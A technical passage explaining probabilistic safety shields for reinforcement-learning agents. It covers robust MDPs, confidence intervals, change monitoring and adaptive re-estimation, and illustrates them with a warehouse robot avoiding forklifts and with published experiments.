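| always waits | 0.167 | 0.444 | X 0.05 and J 0.04 in every round |

The robust calculation selects crossing at once because it has the lowest worst-case risk, but that may not be the safest policy for the real forklift. If the true probabilities are 0.15 for X and 0.01 for J, which the intervals permit, a robot that always waits has a risk of only 0.0625.

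The second row of the table also combines probabilities that no single forklift has. The forklift moves to X with probability 0.05 while the robot waits and 0.15 when it crosses, although the example treats J and X as one zone with one set of probabilities. If the probabilities were the same in both rounds, the worst case would be 0.1615. The recursion can't require them to be the same because it chooses the worst distribution separately for each state and action, a property called rectangularity. The effect is stronger in a full warehouse model, where the same entry of the behaviour model appears in thousands of states.

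*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) shows that this type of recursion generally works only if the choices in different states are independent. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that tying the choices together makes the result less pessimistic but the problem harder. Treating the choices as independent is safe, because the independent choices include every consistent combination, and it will usually be the only practical option.

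Worst-case risks don't suit the δ-shield, however. At the junction with h = 3, the worst-case risk is 0.15 for crossing and 0.1095 for waiting, so the shield allows crossing for δ up to 0.73, compared with 0.531 under the point estimates. A shield with δ = 0.6 would therefore block crossing under the point estimates but allow it under the worst-case risks, because uncertainty also raises the risk of the safest action. An absolute bound doesn't have this problem as long as the set contains the estimate, since the worst-case risk is then never below the estimated one.

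### One confidence level for the whole shield

Intervals computed from counts give a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. "Approximately" refers to the width of the intervals and "probably" to the confidence that they contain the true probabilities. A shield uses all the intervals together, so the confidence has to be that all of them contain the true probabilities at once.

The usual method divides the permitted failure probability α equally among the N intervals, so each may fail with probability α/N. The probability that at least one fails is then at most N · α/N = α, even if the errors are related. In the training arena, with 480 intervals and α = 0.05, each interval may fail with a probability of about 0.0001. A margin of ±0.05 then requires 1,973 observations per combination of place and zone, compared with 738 when the 95% confidence applies to each interval separately.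 The required number of observations grows slowly with N, and a hundred times as many intervals would require 2,894 per combination.

For a shield that limits the risk of a whole run, the final guarantee is that, with confidence of at least 1 − α, every policy the shield allows has an accident probability of at most λ in the real environment. The confidence level refers to repeated data collection. With α = 0.05, if many teams recorded the same forklifts and built their own shields, at least 95% of the shields would meet the bound. The guarantee does not limit the accident probability under the remaining shields.

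An operator has only one shield and doesn't know which group it belongs to. With both sources of failure included, the accident probability can be as high as α + (1 − α) · λ. For α = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, this is almost 0.06, so a 95% confidence level undermines a strict safety bound. Raising the confidence level to 99.99% requires only a moderate increase in data, from 1,973 observations to about 3,200 in the same arena.

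The intervals also assume that the engineers fix the number of observations in advance. If they keep recording until the shield allows what they want, the real confidence is lower than the stated one.

### A shield for robust MDPs

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine these parts in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Like the earlier shield for known probabilities, their shield keeps a risk allowance in the state, but it checks each decision against the worst distribution in the set.

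They first compute a number β(s) for each state, which is an upper limit on the risk that a perfectly careful agent would face in the worst case. It is 1 in accident states, and in every other state it satisfies

β(s) ≥ min max Σ P(s′) · β(s′),

with the minimum over actions and the maximum over distributions, as in the robust recursion. As before, the agent declares an allowance q′(s′) for each possible next state. In a state with allowance q, the shield accepts the declaration if no q′(s′) is below β(s′) and

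max Σ P(s′) · q′(s′) ≤ q.

If the agent chooses randomly among several actions, the shield averages the left-hand side over them.

At the junction with the intervals above and λ = 0.18, a robot that waits has to reserve an allowance of 1 for a collision at J. In the worst case, that uses up 0.04 of the 0.18 and leaves an allowance of (0.18 − 0.04)/0.91, or about 0.154, if the forklift stays put. A second wait would leave 0.125, which is below the worst-case minimum of 0.15, so the robot has to cross after one wait. With exact probabilities, it could have waited indefinitely, because its risk would never have exceeded 0.167.

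With λ = 0.12, no shield exists for these intervals, because even crossing at once has a worst-case risk of 0.15. A shield would require either a higher λ or more data. If the forklift kept moving to X in 10% of observations, the upper limit of a single 95% Clopper-Pearson interval would fall below 0.12 after about 1,100 observations.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound, which means that every policy it allows respects the bound for every choice of probabilities in the set. They also prove that the shield always leaves at least one acceptable choice. The probabilities may change during a run and depend on everything that has happened so far. The guarantee therefore covers a driver who behaves differently with a load, provided the probabilities stay inside the intervals in both cases. It doesn't cover a forklift that always loads for exactly eight rounds, because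 its probability of leaving is 0 in some rounds and 1 in another.

Their optimality theorem guarantees that for every policy that is safe throughout the set, the shield allows one that earns almost as much reward, and exactly as much if β is the exact worst-case minimum. The theorem requires that the safety-relevant history determines the full history. A warehouse where new packages appear at random would violate this condition if the safety model left the packages out, though soundness would still hold.

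The shield may block policies that are safe in the real environment but not throughout the set. Another theorem bounds the reward lost this way. For discounted rewards, the bound contains the term T · η, where T is a number of steps and η is the largest total variation between the true probabilities and any in the learned set. Error accumulates here as it does in h · m · ε, which makes the bound loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, η = 0.001 and a learned model in which the safest policy beats the safety bound by 0.05, the theorem permits a loss of about 90% of the largest possible difference in reward, even if every other source of error is zero. In practice, the theorem shows only that the loss disappears as the sets shrink.

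In the implementation, a heuristic rather than the agent decides how to divide the allowance. It gives every next state its β plus the same surplus, as ProSh does with costs. The bound still holds, but the optimality theorem no longer applies to the trained agents, since the best division may give different states different surpluses.

### Sample sizes and returns

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, one used plain frequencies, and two used intervals with an overall confidence of 95%. Of the two that used intervals, one had a list of the possible transitions and the other inferred them from an assumed minimum probability. The six test environments were two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man with one ghost.

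With few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to exist, most clearly in the version of Pac-Man where the controlled agent sometimes slips. Agents with robust shields stayed within the required accident probability, unlike many agents with shields built from plain frequencies. At small sample sizes, the robustly shielded agents were far safer than necessary and earned less reward. As the samples increased towards 20,000 per state and action, their returns came close to those of agents whose shields used the true probabilities.

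The tests included too few episodes to confirm the strictest bounds. In the standard Pac-Man environment, the permitted accident probability was 5%, but even if none of the 45 test episodes per configuration ended in an accident, that would be consistent with a probability of up to 6.4%. The proof is therefore better evidence for the robust shields than the tests are.

The data requirements are also hard to meet outside a simulator. The safety model for Pac-Man has 4,624 states, so 20,000 samples per state come to more than 92 million for each available action. The team drew these samples from a simulator that could produce them for every state and action, whereas a warehouse cannot put its drivers into a dangerous position 20,000 times to observe what they do.

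### Uneven and fixed data

If the data come from an agent's own behaviour, the agent will have visited some states much more often than others. A worst-case calculation then favours familiar actions, because their intervals are narrower. For example, an action with a true risk of 0.05 and a worst case of 0.06 looks safer than a harmless, rarely tried action with a worst case of 0.30.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports this effect in its aircraft environment. The agent found an imperfect route early on, and the robust shield then kept it on that route, even though a safer one might have existed. The final policy had an unsafe episode with probability 8.3%, although the shield's threshold was 5% per decision. The experiment used intervals that narrow faster than PAC intervals but give no guarantee for a finite amount of data. PAC intervals,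 when used instead, sometimes stayed too wide for any action to meet the threshold.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* deals with an agent that has to improve on an existing "baseline" policy using only a fixed data set produced by that policy. One established method, SPIBB, keeps the baseline's choices wherever the data contain too few examples of an action, and improves the policy elsewhere. This assumes that the baseline is safe. The paper removes the assumption by shielding the baseline too, dividing the probability of each blocked action equally among the allowed ones.

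The paper assumes that the possible transitions are known and uses Hoeffding's inequality to derive intervals for their probabilities. It divides a total failure probability of 0.1 among these intervals. The specification is to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state, and the shield applies an absolute bound to each action's worst-case risk of violating it.

This guarantee is weaker than the one from Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. With 90% confidence, every allowed action has an acceptable continuation in the real environment, but the shield does not count the risk the agent has already taken, and the agent may not follow that continuation. At the junction with a limit of 0.18, the worst-case risks are 0.15 for crossing and 0.1765 for waiting, so the shield allows both in every round. A policy of always waiting is "safe" by the paper's definition at this limit because it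 uses only allowed actions, yet its accident probability could be as high as 0.444.

The experiments covered four environments, with 1,000 runs in each. On small data sets, policies learned with a shield generally earned higher rewards than those learned without one, and the advantage was larger in the worst 1% of runs. In a Pac-Man maze with two randomly moving ghosts, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every data set size. On large data sets, both versions earned similar rewards. In some environments, the shielded baseline performed worse as the data grew, because narrower intervals let more of its risky actions pass the fixed threshold.

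The formal guarantee probably didn't apply to the small Pac-Man data sets, where the shield helped most. The maze has 117,649 states with four actions each. Dividing the failure probability among all their transitions leaves an action that occurs 32 times in a given state with a margin of error of at least ±0.5. Few actions near a ghost can then meet the paper's limit of 0.01, so the shield probably has to fall back on the actions that come closest to meeting it. This fallback seems to be useful, but no proof supports it. The paper also judges safety from the rewards. A negative average shows that a policy can reach unsafe states, but the risk can exceed the limit even when the average is positive.

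### Intervals for a behaviour model

Neither robust-shielding paper models other agents separately. The ghosts' positions are part of the state, and their behaviour is part of the transition probabilities. The learning procedure therefore has to estimate a ghost's behaviour again for every position of the controlled agent. A behaviour model based on places and zones needs far fewer intervals (480 in the small arena) and can use each observation in many states.

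The recursion and the soundness theorem carry over when intervals replace the estimated probabilities. The robot's own moves are certain in the safety-relevant MDP, so only the adversaries' turns need intervals, and the result is an ordinary robust MDP. However, the calculation has to include all nearby adversaries together, because treating them one at a time can understate the risk even if every interval is correct.

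Merging positions into zones causes a more serious problem, because it biases the estimates and the intervals cover only random error. Suppose the driver who braked for a robot at X instead hurries to get through first, entering X with probability 0.16 when the robot is there and 0.04 when it is at J. The merged estimate still approaches 0.10. With 200 observations, the interval is wide enough to contain the true 0.16, but with 5,000 it has narrowed and no longer does. The shield then underestimates the risk of crossing, and its guarantee is false even though the stated confidence is still 95%.

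Engineers can prevent this by keeping separate counts for the two positions and merging them only if the frequencies agree. If there are too few observations for that, they can widen each interval by the largest bias they consider plausible, here 0.06 on either side. The wider intervals make the shield stricter, and more data from the merged zone will not reduce the added margin.

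## Checking that the other agents still behave as modelled

Confidence intervals only cover errors that come from having too few observations, so they don't account for a forklift driver whose habits have changed since the recording. If the forklift used to enter X in 10% of rounds, more of the old recordings would only narrow the interval around 0.10, even if the forklift now enters X at a different rate. More data also don't help if the zones leave out something important, such as how long a forklift has been loading.

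### A shield that forces the wrong choice

Suppose the robot at the junction has a shield with no horizon limit and δ = 0.95. In the model, waiting is slightly riskier than crossing, and a shield this strict blocks waiting. The warehouse then changes its delivery schedule. In each round, the forklift now enters X with probability 0.30, still turns into J with probability 0.02, and stays at Y with probability 0.68.

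| Robot's policy | Accident probability in the model | Accident probability after the change |
|---|---|---|
| crosses at once | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| waits once, then crosses | 0.108 | 0.224 |
| waits until the forklift moves | 0.167 | 0.0625 |

The shield still makes the robot cross at once, which is now the most dangerous policy it could follow. Because the shield prevents the robot from waiting, it also stops the robot from discovering the mistake. If the robot loses 500 points for a collision and one point for each round, crossing is now worth about −151 points and waiting about −35. A learning agent that could try both would soon choose to wait.

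A much smaller change would reverse the ranking. If the probability of a turn into J stays at 0.02, waiting becomes safer than crossing once the probability that the forklift enters X exceeds about 0.132. Just above that threshold, crossing is only slightly riskier. At 0.15, for example, crossing has a risk of 0.15 and waiting until the forklift moves has a risk of 0.118.

Robust MDPs solve this problem only if the intervals are wide enough to include the new behaviour. An interval of 0.05 to 0.15 for the probability of a move to X excludes 0.30, even if the engineers derived the interval carefully from old data. The run-time shields of Könighofer and colleagues also keep the behaviour probabilities fixed when they recalculate the risks.

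### Drivers who adapt to the shield

The shield itself can change how the other agents behave. If drivers notice that the robot always crosses while a forklift is at Y, they might hold back and enter X with a probability of only 0.05. New recordings would then support the shield, because crossing would have a risk of 0.05, compared with 0.286 for waiting until the forklift moves. But if the shield had made the robot wait, drivers might have learned to go straight through with probability 0.30, and new recordings would have supported that shield too.

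Neither set of recordings shows how drivers would behave under the other shield. Engineers who change δ or the horizon enough to alter the robot's usual behaviour should therefore check whether their old counts still apply.

A driver who wants a collision can exploit the shield's rules. If the robot always crosses while the forklift is at Y, the driver can cause an accident with probability 1 by waiting there and following the robot into X. A driver who wants the robot out of the way can exploit a stricter shield by parking anywhere that makes the robot wait.

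### Comparing predicted risks with accidents

The first acceptance test compares the predicted risks with how often accidents happen. After its first choice, the robot takes only the safest actions, as in the simulator test of the stored risks. The engineers group the trials by predicted risk and count the collisions in each group.

The engineers should run the trials in arenas that they didn't use for learning. In the training arena, the model's probabilities match the recorded frequencies by construction, so agreement there is weak evidence that the model transfers. A simulator whose forklifts follow the learned model isn't a fair test either, because it checks only the calculation. On a real site, they could replace the robot with a soft dummy.

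An average can match the model's prediction even if the model is wrong in every individual case. If the forklift always loads for exactly eight rounds, crossings at random times may still end in a collision about 10% of the time, as the model predicts. The error appears only when the engineers split the trials by how long the forklift has been at Y. So it helps to split the results by action and by anything the model ignores but a driver might respond to.

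The ranking at the junction reverses at a true risk of 0.132. The test needs about 600 crossings to distinguish this from a true risk of 0.10 with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

### Monitoring the forklifts' moves

Once the robot is in service, the engineers can keep comparing the forklifts' moves with the model. If a forklift enters X with probability 0.10, it should do so about five times in 50 rounds at Y. The probability of 15 or more entries is about 7 in 100,000, so if the engineers saw that many, a change in behaviour would be a much better explanation than chance.

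An alarm that waits for 15 entries would often come too late, though. The table shows what happens with different alarm levels.

| Entries in 50 rounds that trigger an alarm | False alarm if nothing has changed | Alarm if the probability is now 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 2.5% | 96% |
| 12 or more | 0.3% | 86% |
| 15 or more | 0.007% | 55% |

The right alarm level depends on how many probabilities the engineers monitor. Suppose an arena has 160 combinations of place and zone, each with one move of probability 0.10, and the engineers check the counts in batches of 50 rounds per combination. An alarm level of 10 then produces about four false alarms per batch across all the combinations, while a level of 15 produces one in about 85 batches.

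Engineers can also check for changes after every move, without waiting for a batch to finish. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, suggest CUSUM, a standard change-detection method that keeps a running score. For the forklift, the score could rise by 4 for each move to X and fall by 1 for any other move, but never below zero, with an alarm at 20. If the forklift still behaves as modelled, a false alarm occurs on average once in about 4,300 rounds. If the probability of a move to X rises to 0.30, the alarm comes after about 34 rounds on average.

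Thirty-four rounds may still be far too many. A shield that forces the robot to cross immediately gives the engineers only one observation per visit to the junction, and every forklift move to X during a crossing is a collision. At a collision risk of 0.30 per crossing, 34 crossings would cause about ten collisions. The monitor should therefore also include the forklift's moves while the robot is safe. The engineers could then detect a new delivery schedule, but not a driver who behaves differently only when the robot is close.

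Changes in rare moves take longer to detect. If the probability of a turn into J doubled from 0.02 to 0.04, the engineers would need about 400 rounds for an 80% chance of noticing the change, again with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

### Varying δ and the horizon

Jansen and colleagues store the risks in a table, so testing several values of δ requires no new model checking. If the model is right, a stricter shield should normally lead to fewer accidents. An increase in accidents suggests that the shield ranks the actions wrongly.

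At the junction without a horizon limit, a shield with δ = 0.9 allows both actions, while one with δ = 0.95 allows only crossing. If the forklift behaves as modelled, the stricter shield lowers the accident probability from 0.107 to 0.10 for a robot that chooses at random among the allowed actions. After the change in schedule, the stricter shield raises that robot's accident probability from 0.24 to 0.30.

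Varying the horizon requires a new calculation for each value, and the results are harder to interpret. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested horizons from 6 to 200 steps in five environments. In one, the agent chooses between two roads and then follows that road for 100 steps. The final policy had an accident in 40.1% of episodes with horizons of up to 75 steps, the same as without a shield, and had none with horizons of 100 or more. Engineers who tried only 12, 25, 50 and 75 steps would have seen identical results and might have concluded that the horizon didn't matter.

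In another environment, where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the share of unsafe episodes fell gradually from 47.1% with a horizon of 6 steps to 1.5% with a horizon of 200, while the agent's average reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24. In the environment with another aircraft, the share of unsafe episodes stayed at 8.2% or 8.3% throughout. Episodes there last only 20 steps, so a longer horizon couldn't have helped, and the remaining accidents must have other causes.

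### Joint calculations and hostile test drivers

A shield that computes the risk from each forklift separately can miss situations in which two of them block the robot together. Engineers can test for this without collecting any data by comparing the shield with a joint model on a small map. With 20 places and two forklifts, the joint model has only 20³ · 3 = 24,000 states. The map should include a passage with two exits and a forklift near each, because a map without such traps would understate the difference between the two calculations. The engineers should compare the allowed actions as well as the risks, since a small difference in risk can change which actions the shield allows.

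They can also train an adversary to cause accidents. This second learning agent controls a forklift in a simulator and earns a reward for each collision with the shielded robot, while the shield stays fixed. At the junction, the adversary would soon learn to wait at Y and follow the robot into X.

Failing this test doesn't make a shield useless, because most drivers are trying to avoid a collision. But the engineers learn which habits the robot's safety depends on, and they can ask whether an ordinary driver might break them by accident. A more realistic test would restrict the adversary to moves whose overall frequencies match the model. The adversary could still enter X in 10% of rounds but choose rounds when the robot is there. A monitor that ignored the robot's position would not notice, so this test checks the monitor as well as the shield.

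### What a record without accidents proves

A record without accidents gives only an upper limit on the accident rate, as with moves that never occur in the recordings. After 300 independent runs without an accident, the engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1% per run. A warehouse with 200 runs a day could still have about two collisions a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 runs without an accident.

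The runs also have to be independent and typical of later operation. Three hundred runs during one driver's shift provide little evidence about other drivers and no data on next year's habits. The engineers can't keep adjusting the shield and restarting the test until it passes, because even if every version had an accident rate of 1%, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of ten attempts would pass.

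### Updating the model during operation

One response to changing behaviour is to re-estimate the probabilities while the system runs and compute a new shield from them. Pranger and colleagues did this for traffic lights. Their shield can overrule the controller at a junction and is designed to balance the queues without intervening too often. The model starts with a rough estimate of how many cars arrive from each direction. The shield then records what happens and, after an initial 1,000 time steps, recalculates its policy every 500 steps.

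Their method gives recent observations more weight. Before adding a new observation, it multiplies all earlier counts for the same state and action by a factor g below 1. In the forklift example, suppose the engineers have 5,000 old observations in which the frequency of moving to X is 0.10, and the probability of that move then rises to 0.30. The table shows the average number of new observations needed before the shield with δ = 0.95 corrects its decisions. The last column shows the typical random error of the estimate while the true probability is still 0.10.

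| Weighting of old counts | New observations until the shield allows waiting | New observations until it blocks crossing | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| all equal (g = 1) | 255 | 1,080 | 0.004 |
| g = 0.999 | 50 | 195 | 0.007 |
| g = 0.99 | 5 | 20 | 0.021 |

With equal weights, a robot that had to cross at every visit would have about 76 collisions before the shield allowed it to wait. With g = 0.99 the shield reacts quickly, but the estimate often goes above 0.132 by chance, so the shield would sometimes block the safer action even though nothing had changed. Combining equal weights with a monitor avoids some of this trade-off, because after an alarm the engineers discard the old counts for the affected places and start counting again.

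Pranger and colleagues tested their shields in a traffic simulator. In one test, 65% of the cars suddenly arrived on a single road. In another, a blocked highway in Helsinki diverted traffic through six shielded junctions. In both, the shields reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude compared with the controller alone. The results show that a shield can adapt to a changing environment, but the tests measured waiting times, not accidents. Mistakes made while learning also do less harm at a traffic light than on a robot. The paper used g = 0.3, which gives the latest observation about 70% of the total weight. Estimates of collision risk would be far too unstable with that setting.

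*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies re-estimation to accident risks. The first shield is very cautious because its model has no observations. The agent then learns by Q-learning, and each move adds to the counts. After every 1,000 episodes, the program re-estimates the model and computes a new shield, whether or not anything has changed. In 5% of steps, the agent picks a random action from all available actions, including those the shield would block. Without these random steps, the agent eventually stopped exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route, and it missed better routes in two environments. In a real warehouse, the random steps would leave one decision in 20 without the shield's protection.

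In most of the five environments, agents with the adaptive shield had about as many accidents during training as agents whose shield used the true probabilities. Near the gravity well, the final policy had an accident in 3.9% of episodes, compared with 99.2% for an agent without a shield. But each new shield changes which actions the agent can take, so the agent has to adjust. After the first update, rewards fell temporarily in three environments.

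Updating more often was not always safer. The table gives the share of unsafe episodes under the final policy, averaged over 100 repetitions. In the two-road environment, the share was zero for every update schedule.

| Episodes between updates | Other aircraft | Predator | Sinkholes | Gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 10.5% | 11.0% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
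| 1,500 | 7.8% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| 2,000 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 8.2% |

With another aircraft present, updating every 250 episodes led to almost twice as many unsafe episodes as updating every 2,000. Early updates rely on few observations and may commit the agent to a poor route, although the paper doesn't test this explanation. Near the gravity well, frequent updates eliminated accidents, but the agent's average reward was negative, at −2.32.

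None of these environments changed during the experiments. The paper assumes that the probabilities are unknown but fixed, and its method gives old and new observations equal weight, so after a change the counts would adapt as slowly as those in the first row of the forklift table. The method can improve a shield as data come in, but an operator who expects drivers' behaviour to change would have to add discounting or a monitor.

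### Treating the other agents as opponents

The alternative is to keep the forklift's possible moves in the model but drop their probabilities. On the forklift's turn, the calculation then takes the highest risk among the possible next states instead of the average. Unlike the classical shield, this version can keep other probabilities, such as the chance the robot slips on a wet floor. The resulting model is a stochastic game between the robot and the forklift.

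*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes a tool that computes such shields. The risks are calculated for the worst case, so they stay valid even if a driver changes habits or learns the shield's rules. But the calculation covers only the moves listed as possible, so it doesn't account for a forklift that moves two places in one round.

In the paper's test, a shield that allowed no risk helped an agent reach its goal while avoiding an adversary. The agent learned quickly, whereas an unshielded agent kept getting caught throughout training. However, the adversary followed a fixed patrol route, so the test didn't include an opponent trying to defeat the shield. In a similar demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, the shield was built on the assumption that a second drone was trying to collide with the agent's drone. The shielded agent never collided. The unshielded one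 eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but took much longer.

The main drawback is that the robot may not be able to do its work. At the junction, neither action is safe in the worst case, as with the classical shield. Both have a risk of 1, so a δ-shield allows both and doesn't help. The calculation is useful only earlier, when the robot can still stay in a bay that forklifts can't enter. If a forklift is nearly always loading at Y, the robot may rarely get to leave the bay.

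Computing time can also increase. Pranger and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that treats the traffic-light controller as an opponent. With queues of up to nine cars per road, the earlier method took 632 seconds to compute a shield, while theirs took 0.158 seconds. With ten cars, the earlier method exceeded the 900-second limit. These shields optimize long-run averages, and the two programs use different algorithms, so we can infer little from the gap about the time needed to compute collision risks. With a fixed horizon, replacing an average with a maximum takes hardly any extra time per state. The number of states is still a problem, and the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* can handle only small state spaces because it stores every state individually.

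Engineers could use learned probabilities for forklift drivers whose moves still match the model, and assume worst-case moves for a driver who is new or has triggered an alarm. The robot would then keep its distance from that driver's forklift until the engineers had enough new observations. After 300 rounds at Y, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of error of about ±0.08, which is too wide to tell whether crossing or waiting is safer if the new frequency is close to 0.132.
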